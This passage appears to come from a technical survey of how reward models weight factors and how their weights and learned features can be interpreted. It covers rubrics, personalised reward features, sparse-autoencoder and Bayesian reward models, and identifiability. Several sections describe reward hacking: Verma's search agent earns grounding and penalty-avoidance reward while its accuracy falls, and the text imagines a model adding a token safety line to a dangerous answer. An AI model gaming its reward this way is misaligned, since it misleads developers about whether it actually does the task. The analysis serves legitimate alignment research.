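Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their attributes were highly correlated with verbosity. Because the gate can't assign negative weights, any combination of these attributes would tend to favour longer answers. They therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score from each attribute:

adjusted score_i = score_i − λ_i × verbosity score.

They chose each λ_i so that the adjusted attribute had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers.

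Suppose a long answer scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.80 for verbosity, while a short one scores 0.65 and 0.40. If we subtract λ times verbosity from helpfulness, with λ = 0.25, the long answer's adjusted helpfulness is 0.50 and the short answer's is 0.55, so the short answer now scores higher.

The correction works only on average. The formula subtracts as much from an answer that needs to be long as from one that is padded. Removing the correlation with length from each attribute also doesn't guarantee that their weighted sum is free of it, especially when the weights change from prompt to prompt.

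The attributes can still be correlated. If helpfulness and correctness always received the same score, comparisons could determine only the sum of their weights. Someone who saw a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0 on correctness might wrongly conclude that correctness didn't matter. If the weights aren't fitted to people's choices at all, then even the sum is untested. For example, if a designer gives equal weight to safety and to three attributes that all measure helpfulness, helpfulness gets three-quarters of the total weight.

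### What a gate's weight shows

Suppose someone asks about the dose of a medicine, and the gate gives most of the weight to safety.

| Attribute | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Weighted difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Correctness | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.075 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.060 |
| Total | 1 | 0.815 | 0.800 | +0.015 |

Answer A wins because it is more correct. Safety supplies about two-thirds of each answer's score, but it doesn't affect which one wins because both are equally safe. If B's safety score were 0.2, safety would add 0.42 to A's lead and decide the comparison. The safety weight shows how much a difference in safety would count, but someone has to compare the answers to see whether they differ.

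Multiplying each weight by the difference in scores gives the same kind of list as the reward difference explanations for the office robot's routes. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Beyond Routing Weights* to interpret sparse mixture-of-experts reward models, in which a gate weights the scores of several small networks called experts. Earlier work described each expert by the prompts on which it had the most weight. Wang, Mu and colleagues point out that these prompts show an expert's topics but not what makes it score an answer highly. For each expert, they instead find the ten pairs of answers whose weighted scores differ most, and have a language model describe what those pairs have in common.

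They compared ways of selecting examples on a model with 20 experts, trained on comparisons from Reddit. The expert and the full model preferred the same answer in 93.4% of pairs selected by weighted difference, 85.6% of those selected by the difference in the expert's scores without the weight, and 77.9% of those selected by the gate's weight alone. Five human annotators found the examples chosen by weighted difference more coherent than those from three other interpretable reward models.

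The agreement figure partly follows from the selection rule, because a large weighted difference moves the total in the same direction. A more direct test is to remove the expert and see whether the other answer wins. This happened for 7.9% of the pairs selected by weighted difference and 8.3% of those selected by the gate's weight, so selecting by weighted difference was no better at finding pairs that a single expert decided. This may be because other experts often favour the same answer when one expert's difference is large.

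High agreement can be a sign of failure. When the researchers removed the training penalties that keep the experts different, agreement rose to 99.8%, but removing an expert changed the winner in only 0.02% of pairs, because the experts had become nearly identical. For a single pair of answers, the weighted differences account for the score exactly. A general description of an expert is much less certain, and Wang, Mu and colleagues say their results do not prove they have found the true structure of people's preferences.

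### Criteria that overlap or matter little

A rubric usually turns each factor into a yes-or-no question. If an answer meets criteria with weights of 3 and 1 but fails one with a weight of 2, its score is 4/6, or about 0.67. Some rubrics also include penalties. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, subtracts these from the total but never lets the score fall below 0. An answer that earns 3 points and incurs a penalty of 4 therefore scores 0, and another mistake would not lower its score.

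The simplest choice is to weight every criterion equally. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give two examples of how this can favor the worse answer. In the first, one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If the only criteria are correctness, a heading and a friendly closing, the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. In the second, an answer that makes a recommendation about longer hours beats one that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, because three criteria all describe that recommendation.

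To set the weights, Yang and colleagues have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and say which matters more for the prompt. They ask about each pair in both orders and treat the criteria as equally important if the two replies conflict. If both replies favour the same criterion, its weight should be α times the other's. They put these ratios in a matrix and calculate its principal eigenvector, which gives weights that match every ratio if the ratios are consistent and a compromise if they aren't. If the judgements conflict too much, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, the language model compares the criteria again.

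With α = 3, correctness gets 0.6 of the weight in the Paris example, and the heading and the closing get 0.2 each, so the correct answer now scores 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.4. But with five minor criteria instead of two, correctness would get 3/8 of the weight and the minor criteria 5/8, so the wrong answer would score higher again. Overlapping criteria also keep separate weights, so if the language model judges all five criteria in the second example equally important, the recommendation still counts three times.

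The researchers tested the weights on six collections of answer pairs with known preferences. Every method used the same criteria and the same judgements of whether each answer met them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, with ties counting as half. RRD-WU, an earlier method, reduces the weights of correlated criteria but does not account for their importance.

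| Test set | Equal weights | Weights set directly by a language model | RRD-WU | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

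Pairwise importance did best on every set, although the researchers chose α and the tolerance for conflicts separately for each set. Correcting for overlap alone gave nearly two-thirds of the average improvement over equal weights. Even the best weights left 18% to 39% of pairs in the wrong order. Many errors must therefore come from the criteria or the judgements.

The weights also mattered in training. Yang and colleagues used rubric scores as the reward for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with pairwise importance.

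*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps overlapping criteria. A language model writes criteria from the perspectives of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The researchers delete only criteria with identical wording, because they think similar criteria from several roles can be a sign of importance. If criteria from three roles require, in different words, that the answer admit uncertainty, and each has a weight of 2, that requirement counts for 6, twice as much as a core requirement from a single role. But the same language model plays all five roles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

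The roles are more useful for finding missing criteria. Fu and colleagues give the example of a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric from a single generic evaluator gave the highest weights to listing all the companies and describing each one's strategy and history. The rubric from the five roles instead rewarded acknowledging that the request was impractical and limiting its scope. Reweighting the first rubric could not have produced this result because it lacked those criteria. With the language model GPT-OSS-120B, the five-role rubrics had 74.5% accuracy at identifying the better answer on RewardBench 2, compared with 64.4% for the best single-evaluator method.

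### Comparing weights with panels and graders

Weights set by experts can also look wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and computer tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 12 rubrics, the votes didn't distinguish between criteria, so there was no ranking to compare with the weights. In the other 48, the average rank correlation between the weights and the votes was only 0.195. In ten of these it was negative, so criteria with higher weights tended to get fewer votes.

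However, a language model played all five expert roles on the panel. A negative correlation therefore shows that the human authors and the model disagreed, but not which was right. Five votes can produce only six different totals, so many criteria must tie, and a short rubric could have a negative correlation by chance.

Aich and colleagues also calculated how much of its score an answer would keep if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. In the worst case, where the failed criterion was the essential one with the smallest weight, the answer kept 95.0% on average. This partly reflects the length of the rubrics. With 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails one keeps exactly 95%. In a long rubric, each failure can therefore lower the score only slightly, even if the weights are in the right order.

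If experts have already graded some answers, regression can recover the weight they gave each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with 1,240 students' answers to four university chemistry questions. The data recorded which of 27 criteria each answer met and the total score from a teaching assistant, but not the weight of each criterion. Least-squares regression gave weights close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions the weighted sum explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores.

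The teaching assistants had probably used a marking scheme with whole-number points, which is an ideal case for a weighted sum. The close fit shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but not that the points reflected what mattered most in the chemistry. The fit also relied on human judgements of whether each answer met each criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch used a language model instead, its judgements matched the human graders' 78.0% of the time, or 80.7% with five examples in the prompt. At the higher rate, an answer with eight criteria would have between one and two wrong judgements on average, regardless of the weights.

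### When a model exploits the separate terms

A poorly weighted rubric does more damage in reinforcement learning, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Rao and Callison-Burch saw a mild version of this when they trained a small language model to follow instructions. Its average rubric score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. An exploratory breakdown showed the largest gains in style, phrasing and format, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

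*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a more serious problem with a model that answered questions by searching a collection of documents. The model's reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The main one, F1, measured the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. A grounding term rewarded answers whose words appeared in the retrieved documents. The other three terms penalized the model for making many tool calls, repeating similar searches and writing invalid commands.

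Held-out accuracy improved at first, and by step 500 the model answered about 26.8% of questions exactly right. By step 1,000, accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training reward had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%. Earning points for grounding and avoiding penalties had proved easier than answering correctly. Verma also mentions heavy searching, but the log for step 1,000 records only about one search per question, which a penalty on tool calls would encourage.

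Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the answers became so long that they were cut off. Verma doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that the problem was the form of the reward, and that changing the weights would only lead the model to exploit it in another way. This is too strong as a general claim. If the other four terms together can change the reward by at most 0.05, the model can't gain by giving up more than 0.05 of F1. Larger weights would let it gain by giving up more F1, and taking the minimum of the terms instead of their sum, as in temporal logic, would prevent this.

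Verma instead multiplied the four other terms by a number that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other terms),

where σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a correct answer. The table applies both formulas to some invented answers.

| Answer | F1 | Other terms | Weighted sum | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
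| Wrong but well grounded | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partly right and well grounded | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Mostly right but poorly grounded | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Right and well grounded | 1 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Wrong after many wasted searches | 0 | −0.4 | −0.40 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, the partly right answer scores higher than the mostly right one because it is better grounded. The multiplier reverses this order. Berducci and colleagues' hierarchical reward uses a similar idea. But the last row shows that Verma's formula removes penalties as well as bonuses when the answer is wrong. The reward therefore gives a model little incentive to avoid wasted searches on questions it is likely to get wrong. Verma warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the multiplier removes nearly all of the feedback about behaviour.

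Verma reports that the multiplier stopped the exploitation. In a later test without the multiplier, however, training didn't collapse, although the results were worse and declined over time. The weighted sum may therefore explain the loss of accuracy better than it explains the collapse. With F1 as the only reward, the model made far too many tool calls and training collapsed.

The tests of individual terms are incomplete. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the tool-call penalty at about step 250, and the one without the repetition penalty had not produced a result. The final model's performance is also uncertain, because its average accuracy was 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another. Both used 500 questions per dataset, and Verma had not found why the results differed.

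## Factors discovered in human preference data

People often can't say why they prefer one answer to another, so a fixed list of attributes may leave out what mattered to them. A reward model can instead learn its factors from people's comparisons of answers. Researchers then have to work out what each factor means, and some factors may have no clear meaning.

### Shared factors and personal weights

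Most reward models pool everyone's comparisons. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A to a subjective question and 49% prefer answer B. A system that always gives A disappoints 49% of people every time, and one that picks at random in those proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this example to argue for a separate reward for each person. André Barreto also led the original work on successor features, and the new model has the same linear form:

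r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h,

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and h is the person. Everyone shares the factors φ, but each person has their own weights w_h.

For example, suppose the factors measure length and technical detail, and one answer scores 1 higher than another on length and 2 higher on detail. For a reader with weights of −1 on length and 1 on detail, the first answer's reward is higher by −1 + 2 = 1, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will choose it 73% of the time. For a reader whose weight on detail is only 0.2, the difference is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, and the predicted rate is 35%.

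The model learns the factors from comparisons labeled with an anonymous rater ID. A neural network computes the factors of both answers, and the model multiplies the differences by that rater's weights to predict the choice. Training adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together. For a new rater, the network stays fixed and the model fits only their weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression. With 32 factors, this means estimating 32 numbers instead of retraining a network with two billion parameters.

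The right number of factors depends on the data. A model with too few can't represent how people differ, while one with too many can give each rater a separate set of factors. That amounts to training a separate reward model for each rater and provides little that is useful for a new person.

Two other teams proposed nearly the same design at about the same time, in versions called PReF and LoRe. PReF also selects informative questions to ask a new person. LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Someone who dislikes long answers therefore can't put a negative weight on length, so the model needs a separate factor for brevity.

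### Why more answers can't replace more raters

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average error on the training data can be from its average error over the whole population. Suppose m raters each compare n pairs, and the error on each comparison lies between 0 and 1. Let V_within be the variance of the error across one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and let V_between be the variance of people's average errors. For a given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

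(1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))],

where g = ln(2/δ).

Collecting more answers from each rater shrinks only the term V_within/n, because those answers give more information about that rater but not about anyone else. Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 20 raters and 50 answers each, the bound is about 0.150. With unlimited answers from the same 20 people, it is still 0.148. With one answer from each of 1,000 people, the same total as in the first case, it falls to 0.020.

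Taken literally, the bound implies that it is best to collect a single answer from each of as many people as possible. That would not work well for the reward-features model, because one comparison gives very little information about a rater's weights. The bound applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. Barreto and colleagues also prove a version for the model that best fits the data. This version includes a term that grows with the variety of models under consideration, and allowing separate weights for each rater increases that variety. They note that if everyone has the same preferences, personal weights bring no benefit and can increase the amount of data needed.

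### Adapting to simulated users

To test the model, the researchers simulated users whose preferences they knew exactly. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, including its length, its proportion of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each property, which gives 8,192 possible users. The researchers did not give the model these properties. It learned 32 factors from the choices of 60 simulated users on UltraFeedback, using Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, and then had to predict the choices of 500 new users.

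| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy on other comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model without personal weights reached 62.6%, so a new user who answers only five questions would be better off with that model. By ten questions, the personal weights are clearly better. The result for 30 questions is less certain than it looks in the table, because its 99% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either way.

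The researchers also refitted the last layer of the ordinary model to each new user's ten answers. The refitted model reached only 62.9%, and they conclude that factors learned without distinguishing between people don't capture how people differ. This may be right, but refitting the layer meant learning 1,024 weights from ten answers, while the new model had only 32 to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the factors.

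Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed at about chance when the prompt included ten of a simulated user's earlier choices. The simulated users had tastes that a language model has little reason to expect, such as a liking for alliteration or a dislike of vowels. When the user preferred the more helpful answer, the models reached 62.0% and 63.9%. But Gemini reached 63.4% without any examples, so it wasn't learning from them.

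Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned factor can be interpreted as a criterion people use. They knew the 13 true criteria in their experiment, so they could have compared the learned factors with them, but they report no such comparison. Accurate predictions don't confirm the interpretation, because a different mixture of the factors would give the same predictions, as with coffee plus mail and coffee minus mail. The factors' signs are also arbitrary, so a weight of −0.5 on the seventh factor doesn't indicate a dislike until someone finds out what that factor measures and in which direction.

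### Recovering the weights of an existing reward

Another experiment used publicly available reward models in place of users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for a second dataset, PersonalLLM. The researchers learned factors from the choices of all but one of these reward models, then fitted weights for the remaining one from 50 of its choices. In most cases, the resulting predictions were at least as accurate as those of the ordinary model and the refitted one.

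One way to recover an unknown reward is to express it as a mixture of factors learned from other rewards. A simpler version, in which the existing rewards are themselves the factors, shows which comparisons help. Suppose the target is 0.7 times reward A plus 0.3 times reward B. If A and B both favour the same answer, so does every mixture with positive weights, so the choice gives no information about the weights. Now suppose A favours the first answer by 1 and B favours the second by 2. The target favours the first by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and this choice shows that the weight on A is more than twice the weight on B. Further disagreements between A and B would narrow down the ratio.

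Existing reward models agree on most comparisons, partly because each reflects an average over many people. Barreto and colleagues therefore kept only the comparisons on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. This makes the test more informative about individual differences, but the results don't show how much personal weights would help on typical comparisons.

Recovered weights also may not show how the target was built. If A and B give nearly proportional scores, the choices can't separate their weights, as with other correlated factors. If the target rewards something that neither A nor B measures, the fitted weights may partly reflect that.

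These experiments used simulated users rather than real people. Barreto and colleagues expect the advantage to be larger with real people, because reward models smooth out some of the differences between individuals. But real people also give inconsistent answers, which the simulated users never did.

### Scoring answers with a sparse autoencoder

The reward-features model learns a few dozen factors that may each combine several ideas. SARM, the reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead has tens of thousands of factors, only a small fraction of which are active for any answer. This design is meant to make each factor correspond to a single idea.

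A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that turns one list of numbers into a much longer list, sets most of the entries to zero and approximates the original list from the rest. To train it, the researchers passed 50 million pieces of text through Llama-3 and recorded the middle layer's activity at the end of each sentence, where they expected the activity to reflect the whole sentence's meaning instead of one word's. In the 8B version, this activity is a list of 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder has 65,536 factors, 16 times as many, and keeps only the 192 most active.

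The researchers then discarded the upper half of the language model and gave each of the autoencoder's factors a weight. The reward is the sum of the active factors, each multiplied by its weight. They trained the weights on 80,000 comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry method. The autoencoder stayed fixed, but training also changed the layers below it. This makes the factors harder to interpret, because the autoencoder learned to describe the original network's activity, and a factor may respond to different texts once that activity has changed. The researchers labeled the factors only after this training, so the labels at least describe the final model.

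The largest version of the new model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for Skywork-Reward, an ordinary reward model built on the full Llama-3.1 8B. Most of the gain over Skywork-Reward came from the "ties" category, where questions have several acceptable answers and the new model scored 79.6 against 71.7. It did slightly worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2). Two versions based on a smaller language model scored 62.5 and 64.2.

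Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. The learned factors therefore improve the score, whether or not people can understand them.

### Changing one weight

The SARM paper claims that a person can edit the model's weights one at a time. It tests this by increasing the influence of the factor that best distinguished safer answers from less safe ones in a separate dataset, then comparing the rewards of two groups of answers before and after the change. One group contains the preferred answers to safety questions, and the other contains all the remaining answers, including the rejected answers to those questions.

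Rewards in the first group rose clearly, while the distribution in the second barely changed. This is good evidence that changing a single weight can have a targeted effect. However, the second group mixed rejected safety answers with answers on unrelated topics, so a change among the rejected answers could easily have gone unnoticed. That matters because if the safe and unsafe answers to a question gain the same amount of reward, the safe one is no more likely to be preferred.

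The researchers also didn't train a language model with the edited reward. A model trained to activate the safety factor might learn to do so without becoming safer, for instance by adding a line about respect and responsibility to a dangerous answer.

### Factors and weights that can't be negative

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also score answers with a weighted sum, but the values and weights of their 1,024 factors must all be zero or positive. This constraint comes from older methods for analysing documents, which treat a text as a sum of topics that cannot cancel each other. Because the factors can only add, each one tends to represent a recognisable part of the whole.

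The model is Bayesian, so it represents its uncertainty with probability distributions. For each answer, a language model outputs a distribution instead of a single value for every factor, and the weights have distributions too. During training, the model draws random values from these distributions and uses them to predict which answer people preferred, so it can't rely on a prediction that small changes in those values would overturn. A penalty also keeps the distributions close to a starting assumption that favours small values, which in principle drives unhelpful factors towards zero.

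The penalty may contribute less than this account suggests. With the weight Duan and colleagues usually gave it, 0.00001, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.5%. With a weight one-tenth as large, accuracy was 72.7%. An ordinary reward model scored 64.5%. On that test at least, most of the improvement seems to come from other parts of the design, such as the restriction to non-negative values or the random draws.

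The restriction also means that a penalty has to be expressed as a missed reward, as when "ornament intact" replaced "ornament broken". A harmful answer can therefore score badly only because it lacks something that a better answer has.

For example, suppose one factor measures offering a safe alternative, with weight 0.8, and another measures complying with a dangerous request, with weight 0.05. A refusal with factor values of 1.5 and 0 scores 1.2, and a harmful answer with values of 0 and 2 scores 0.1. The refusal correctly ranks higher, but the harmful answer still receives a small reward for complying. Even the lowest possible weight, 0, would only remove that reward, not penalize compliance.

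The three designs therefore differ in what a reader can learn from the sign of a weight.

| Model | Factor values | Weights | Meaning of a weight's sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Any number | Any number, different for each person | Unclear until someone knows which way the factor runs |
| SARM | Zero or positive | Any number, the same for everyone | Whether activating the factor raises or lowers the reward |
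| Bayesian non-negative | Zero or positive | Zero or positive, the same for everyone | None, because no weight is negative |

### Accuracy and reward hacking

Duan and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B on 40,000 comparisons and tested them on held-out comparisons from the same source and on several other datasets. Accuracy on the held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to 74.2% with their method. On a dataset about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it rose from 70.3% to 83.6%. The method was also more accurate when the training data contained errors. With a quarter of the training labels reversed, it reached 71.8% on held-out comparisons, compared with 66.0% for the ordinary model. The benefit was much smaller for a model that was already strong. Training the 8B Skywork-Reward model further with the method raised its RewardBench score from 93.1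 to 93.6.

The main aim was to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model learns to earn a high reward without giving better answers, often by writing longer ones. The researchers used difficult comparisons in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for the ordinary reward model and 0.12 for theirs. But accuracy on these comparisons rose by only 2.7 percentage points, from 33.6% to about 36%, which is still worse than guessing. Most of the wrong rankings remained, so the model must also have been responding to something else about the worse answers, perhaps their formatting.

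For a more direct test, Duan and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of many answers and measured the quality of the chosen answers with a separate reward model. As selection became stronger, quality eventually fell with the ordinary reward model but not with theirs. This would be expected if the new reward is harder to hack, provided the separate reward model measures quality accurately.

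They also used their reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in 50% of comparisons and the original model's in 22%, and called the rest ties. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred the trained model 51% of the time on average and the original 31%. Training therefore helped, but the trained model was compared only with the original, not with a model trained on an ordinary reward, so we can't conclude from these comparisons that the new reward is harder to hack.

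Duan and colleagues report that training raised average accuracy on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning from 62.8% to 75.0% for one language model and from 55.7% to 62.3% for another. However, the individual scores they list for the untrained models average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 percentage points, not 12.2 and 6.6. Nearly all of the first model's gain came from two tests, one of reading comprehension and one of trivia. For the second model, four of the five alternative reward methods had higher averages than the new one.

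### How the factors get their labels

Both projects had thousands of factors, too many to study by hand, so they used language models to label them. For SARM, GPT-4o received texts with a score for how strongly each activated a factor, then described the pattern and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to interpret the factors with the largest weights, based on answers that strongly activated them.

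Some of SARM's labels look convincing. A factor labelled as harmful advice has a negative weight and responds to passages about stealing credit card details and deleting evidence of a crime. Other labels fit their examples poorly. One of the three texts for "ethical considerations" is a routine offer to answer further questions, yet GPT-4o found no clear exceptions to the pattern. The examples for "derogatory and offensive" include advice on living frugally under a false name. The same sentence about reusable computer code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

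A label that fits every example an annotator reads may still not fit the factor's other activations. Suppose a factor is active on 1,000 answers, and the 20 that activate it most strongly are all about ethics. If half of the other 980 are polite closing remarks, the factor responds to politeness about half the time, but someone who reads only the top 20 wouldn't know. The top 20 also don't show how many answers about ethics fail to activate the factor. If most of them fail to, increasing the factor's weight would be an unreliable way to make ethics count more in the reward. The SARM paper acknowledges that the factors aren't guaranteed to match human concepts.

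The labels for the non-negative model raise a further problem, because they include "unsafe direct compliance" and "low-quality outputs" even though no factor can lower the reward. If these labels were accurate, making an answer more unsafe or lower in quality would raise its reward or leave it unchanged. Such a factor may instead respond to every answer on a dangerous topic, including refusals. Reading only the answers that activate a factor most would not distinguish these cases. One has to compare the two answers in a pair, as with the sparse mixture-of-experts models described earlier.

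Duan and colleagues checked whether the same kinds of factor appear when they repeat the training. They grouped the labels into seven families, such as refusing unsafe requests and giving step-by-step guidance, and looked for them in two repeat runs, one run with a different language model and one with different data. They report that all seven families recur across these settings, but their list shows that only four appear every time. Mathematical problem-solving, for example, is missing from one of the repeat runs and from the run with a different language model.

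The list also assigns some factors to more than one family. In one repeat run, factor 823 appears under both refusing unsafe requests and complying with them. With a different language model, factor 146 appears under shallow answers, step-by-step guidance and unsafe compliance. If one factor can fit such different descriptions, matching descriptions across runs are weak evidence that the factors are the same. Duan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that, under strict conditions, the factors are unique apart from their order and scale.

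Stricter tests would use the labels to make predictions. Someone who sees only the label "refuses unsafe requests" would read new answers, including many that don't activate the factor, and guess which ones do. They could then rewrite an answer so that it no longer refuses and check whether the factor's value falls while the others stay roughly the same. A label that passed both tests would still only describe what the factor responds to, but it would rest on more than a few examples chosen because they activate the factor.

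## Whether the factors reflect the structure of the task

A factor can have an accurate label and still be an arbitrary choice. In the office robot example, someone could label a factor "coffee plus mail" and correctly predict its value on every new run, but countless other factors would give the robot the same reward.

### The same reward from different factors

Write the factors as a list φ and the weights as a list w, so that the reward is φ·w. A square matrix A turns φ into a new list, Aφ, whose entries are mixtures of the old factors. If A is invertible, which means that one can work back from the new factors to the old ones, some list of weights always undoes the mixing. That list is A^(−T)w, where A^T is A with its rows and columns swapped, and A^(−T) is the inverse of A^T:

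(Aφ)·(A^(−T)w) = φ·(A^T A^(−T)w) = φ·w.

The first step moves A to the other side of the product, which swaps its rows and columns. A^T then cancels against its inverse.

The rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the earlier mixture, coffee + mail and coffee − mail. The weights change from 1 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25, so the reward is still 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 for coffee alone and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for mail alone.

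The successor features become Aψ, and the same cancellation leaves the value of every action unchanged, so the behaviour is also the same. The Bradley-Terry model's predictions don't change either. Therefore no record of rewards, choices or behaviour can be evidence for one list of factors over the other.

Collecting data from many people or tasks doesn't rule out the mixture, because the same matrix works for all of them. A second user with weights of 0.5 for coffee and 1 for mail gets weights of 0.75 and −0.25 on the new factors. Only an extra requirement can exclude the mixture. A ban on negative weights, for example, would do so for the second user but not for the first.

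### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

A learner that sees only behaviour faces another problem, because different rewards can lead to the same policy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which it may do because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

They study agents that choose better actions more often but never rule any action out. For such an agent, an earlier result lists every reward that would produce a given policy π over a run of fixed length:

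r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s')].

Here ν can be any set of numbers, one for each state and time step, as long as ν is 0 at the end of the run. Each choice of ν gives a different reward but the same policy.

If the designer raises ν by 1 in the mailroom, every step that ends there gets 0.9 less reward (unless it also ends the run), and every step that begins there gets 1 more. The two changes cancel, as the bonuses do in the Taxi task, so the robot behaves exactly as before. But anyone who read the new reward would think the user disliked visits to the mailroom.

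Adding comparisons between runs that start in different places can expose this kind of change, because a run that starts in the mailroom gains 1 and the others gain nothing. Mixing the factors doesn't change the reward, so the added comparisons can't expose it.

### Three meanings of "real"

Whether the factors are "real" depends on what we want from them. They might match what the designer or rater cares about (preference match), be things an agent can change one at a time (separate control), or remain useful for tasks nobody had in mind when choosing them (transfer).

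A factor can meet some of these criteria but not others. The robot's distance from the mailroom is useful in many tasks, and the robot can easily change it, but nobody cares about it for its own sake. Coffee and mail matter separately to the user even when, as in the earlier example, every trip delivers both.

The best evidence that the factors match people's preferences comes from changing one thing about an outcome, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether people's judgements and the learned reward change together. Predicting people's choices is weaker evidence, because the factors can be mixed into new ones and reweighted without changing the predictions.

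Showing separate control requires finding a policy that changes one factor and leaves the others alone. Grimm and Singh's score measures roughly this, since it is higher when the parts can be collected separately. The test for separate control does count against the mixture, because the robot can deliver coffee without mail but can't raise coffee − mail while keeping coffee + mail the same. To do that, it would have to take some mail back.

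Evidence that the factors transfer to new tasks has to come from tasks that played no part in choosing them. A good result is stronger evidence for the list as a whole than for any one factor, since a list of mixtures of those factors can represent the same rewards. The choice of individual factors does matter, however, if the agent learns a separate policy for each one.

### Assuming few changes or few factors

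One way to narrow the choice is to assume the reward is simple. Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to change during a run and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. They call this sparsity, though it limits changes over time rather than the number of non-zero weights.

Suppose the office worker wants coffee in the morning and mail in the afternoon. The algorithm starts at the end of the day and works backwards, extending the last period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the robot's policy. When that fails, it starts a new period. Shehab and colleagues prove that no other explanation has fewer switches. This is because the algorithm places each switch, counting from the end, as early as possible, so no other explanation can place the corresponding switch earlier.

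This determines the minimum number of switches, but not always their timing, because some switches might come later in another explanation with equally few. It doesn't determine the reward either, since adding 5 to every reward throughout the day changes neither the policy nor the number of switches.

They also assume that a small number of factors can generate all the rewards, with both the factors and the weights unknown. They arrange the rewards in a matrix with one column per time step and look for a solution that minimises the matrix's rank, which is the number of factors needed. Minimising rank exactly is hard in general, so they use a standard approximation.

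If the worker's weights on coffee and mail are 1 and 0.5 in the morning and 0.5 and 1 in the afternoon, two factors are enough. But the method can't distinguish coffee and mail from their sum and difference, because those are also two factors. If the weights never change, the whole reward can be a single factor. A low-rank assumption is therefore informative only when priorities vary.

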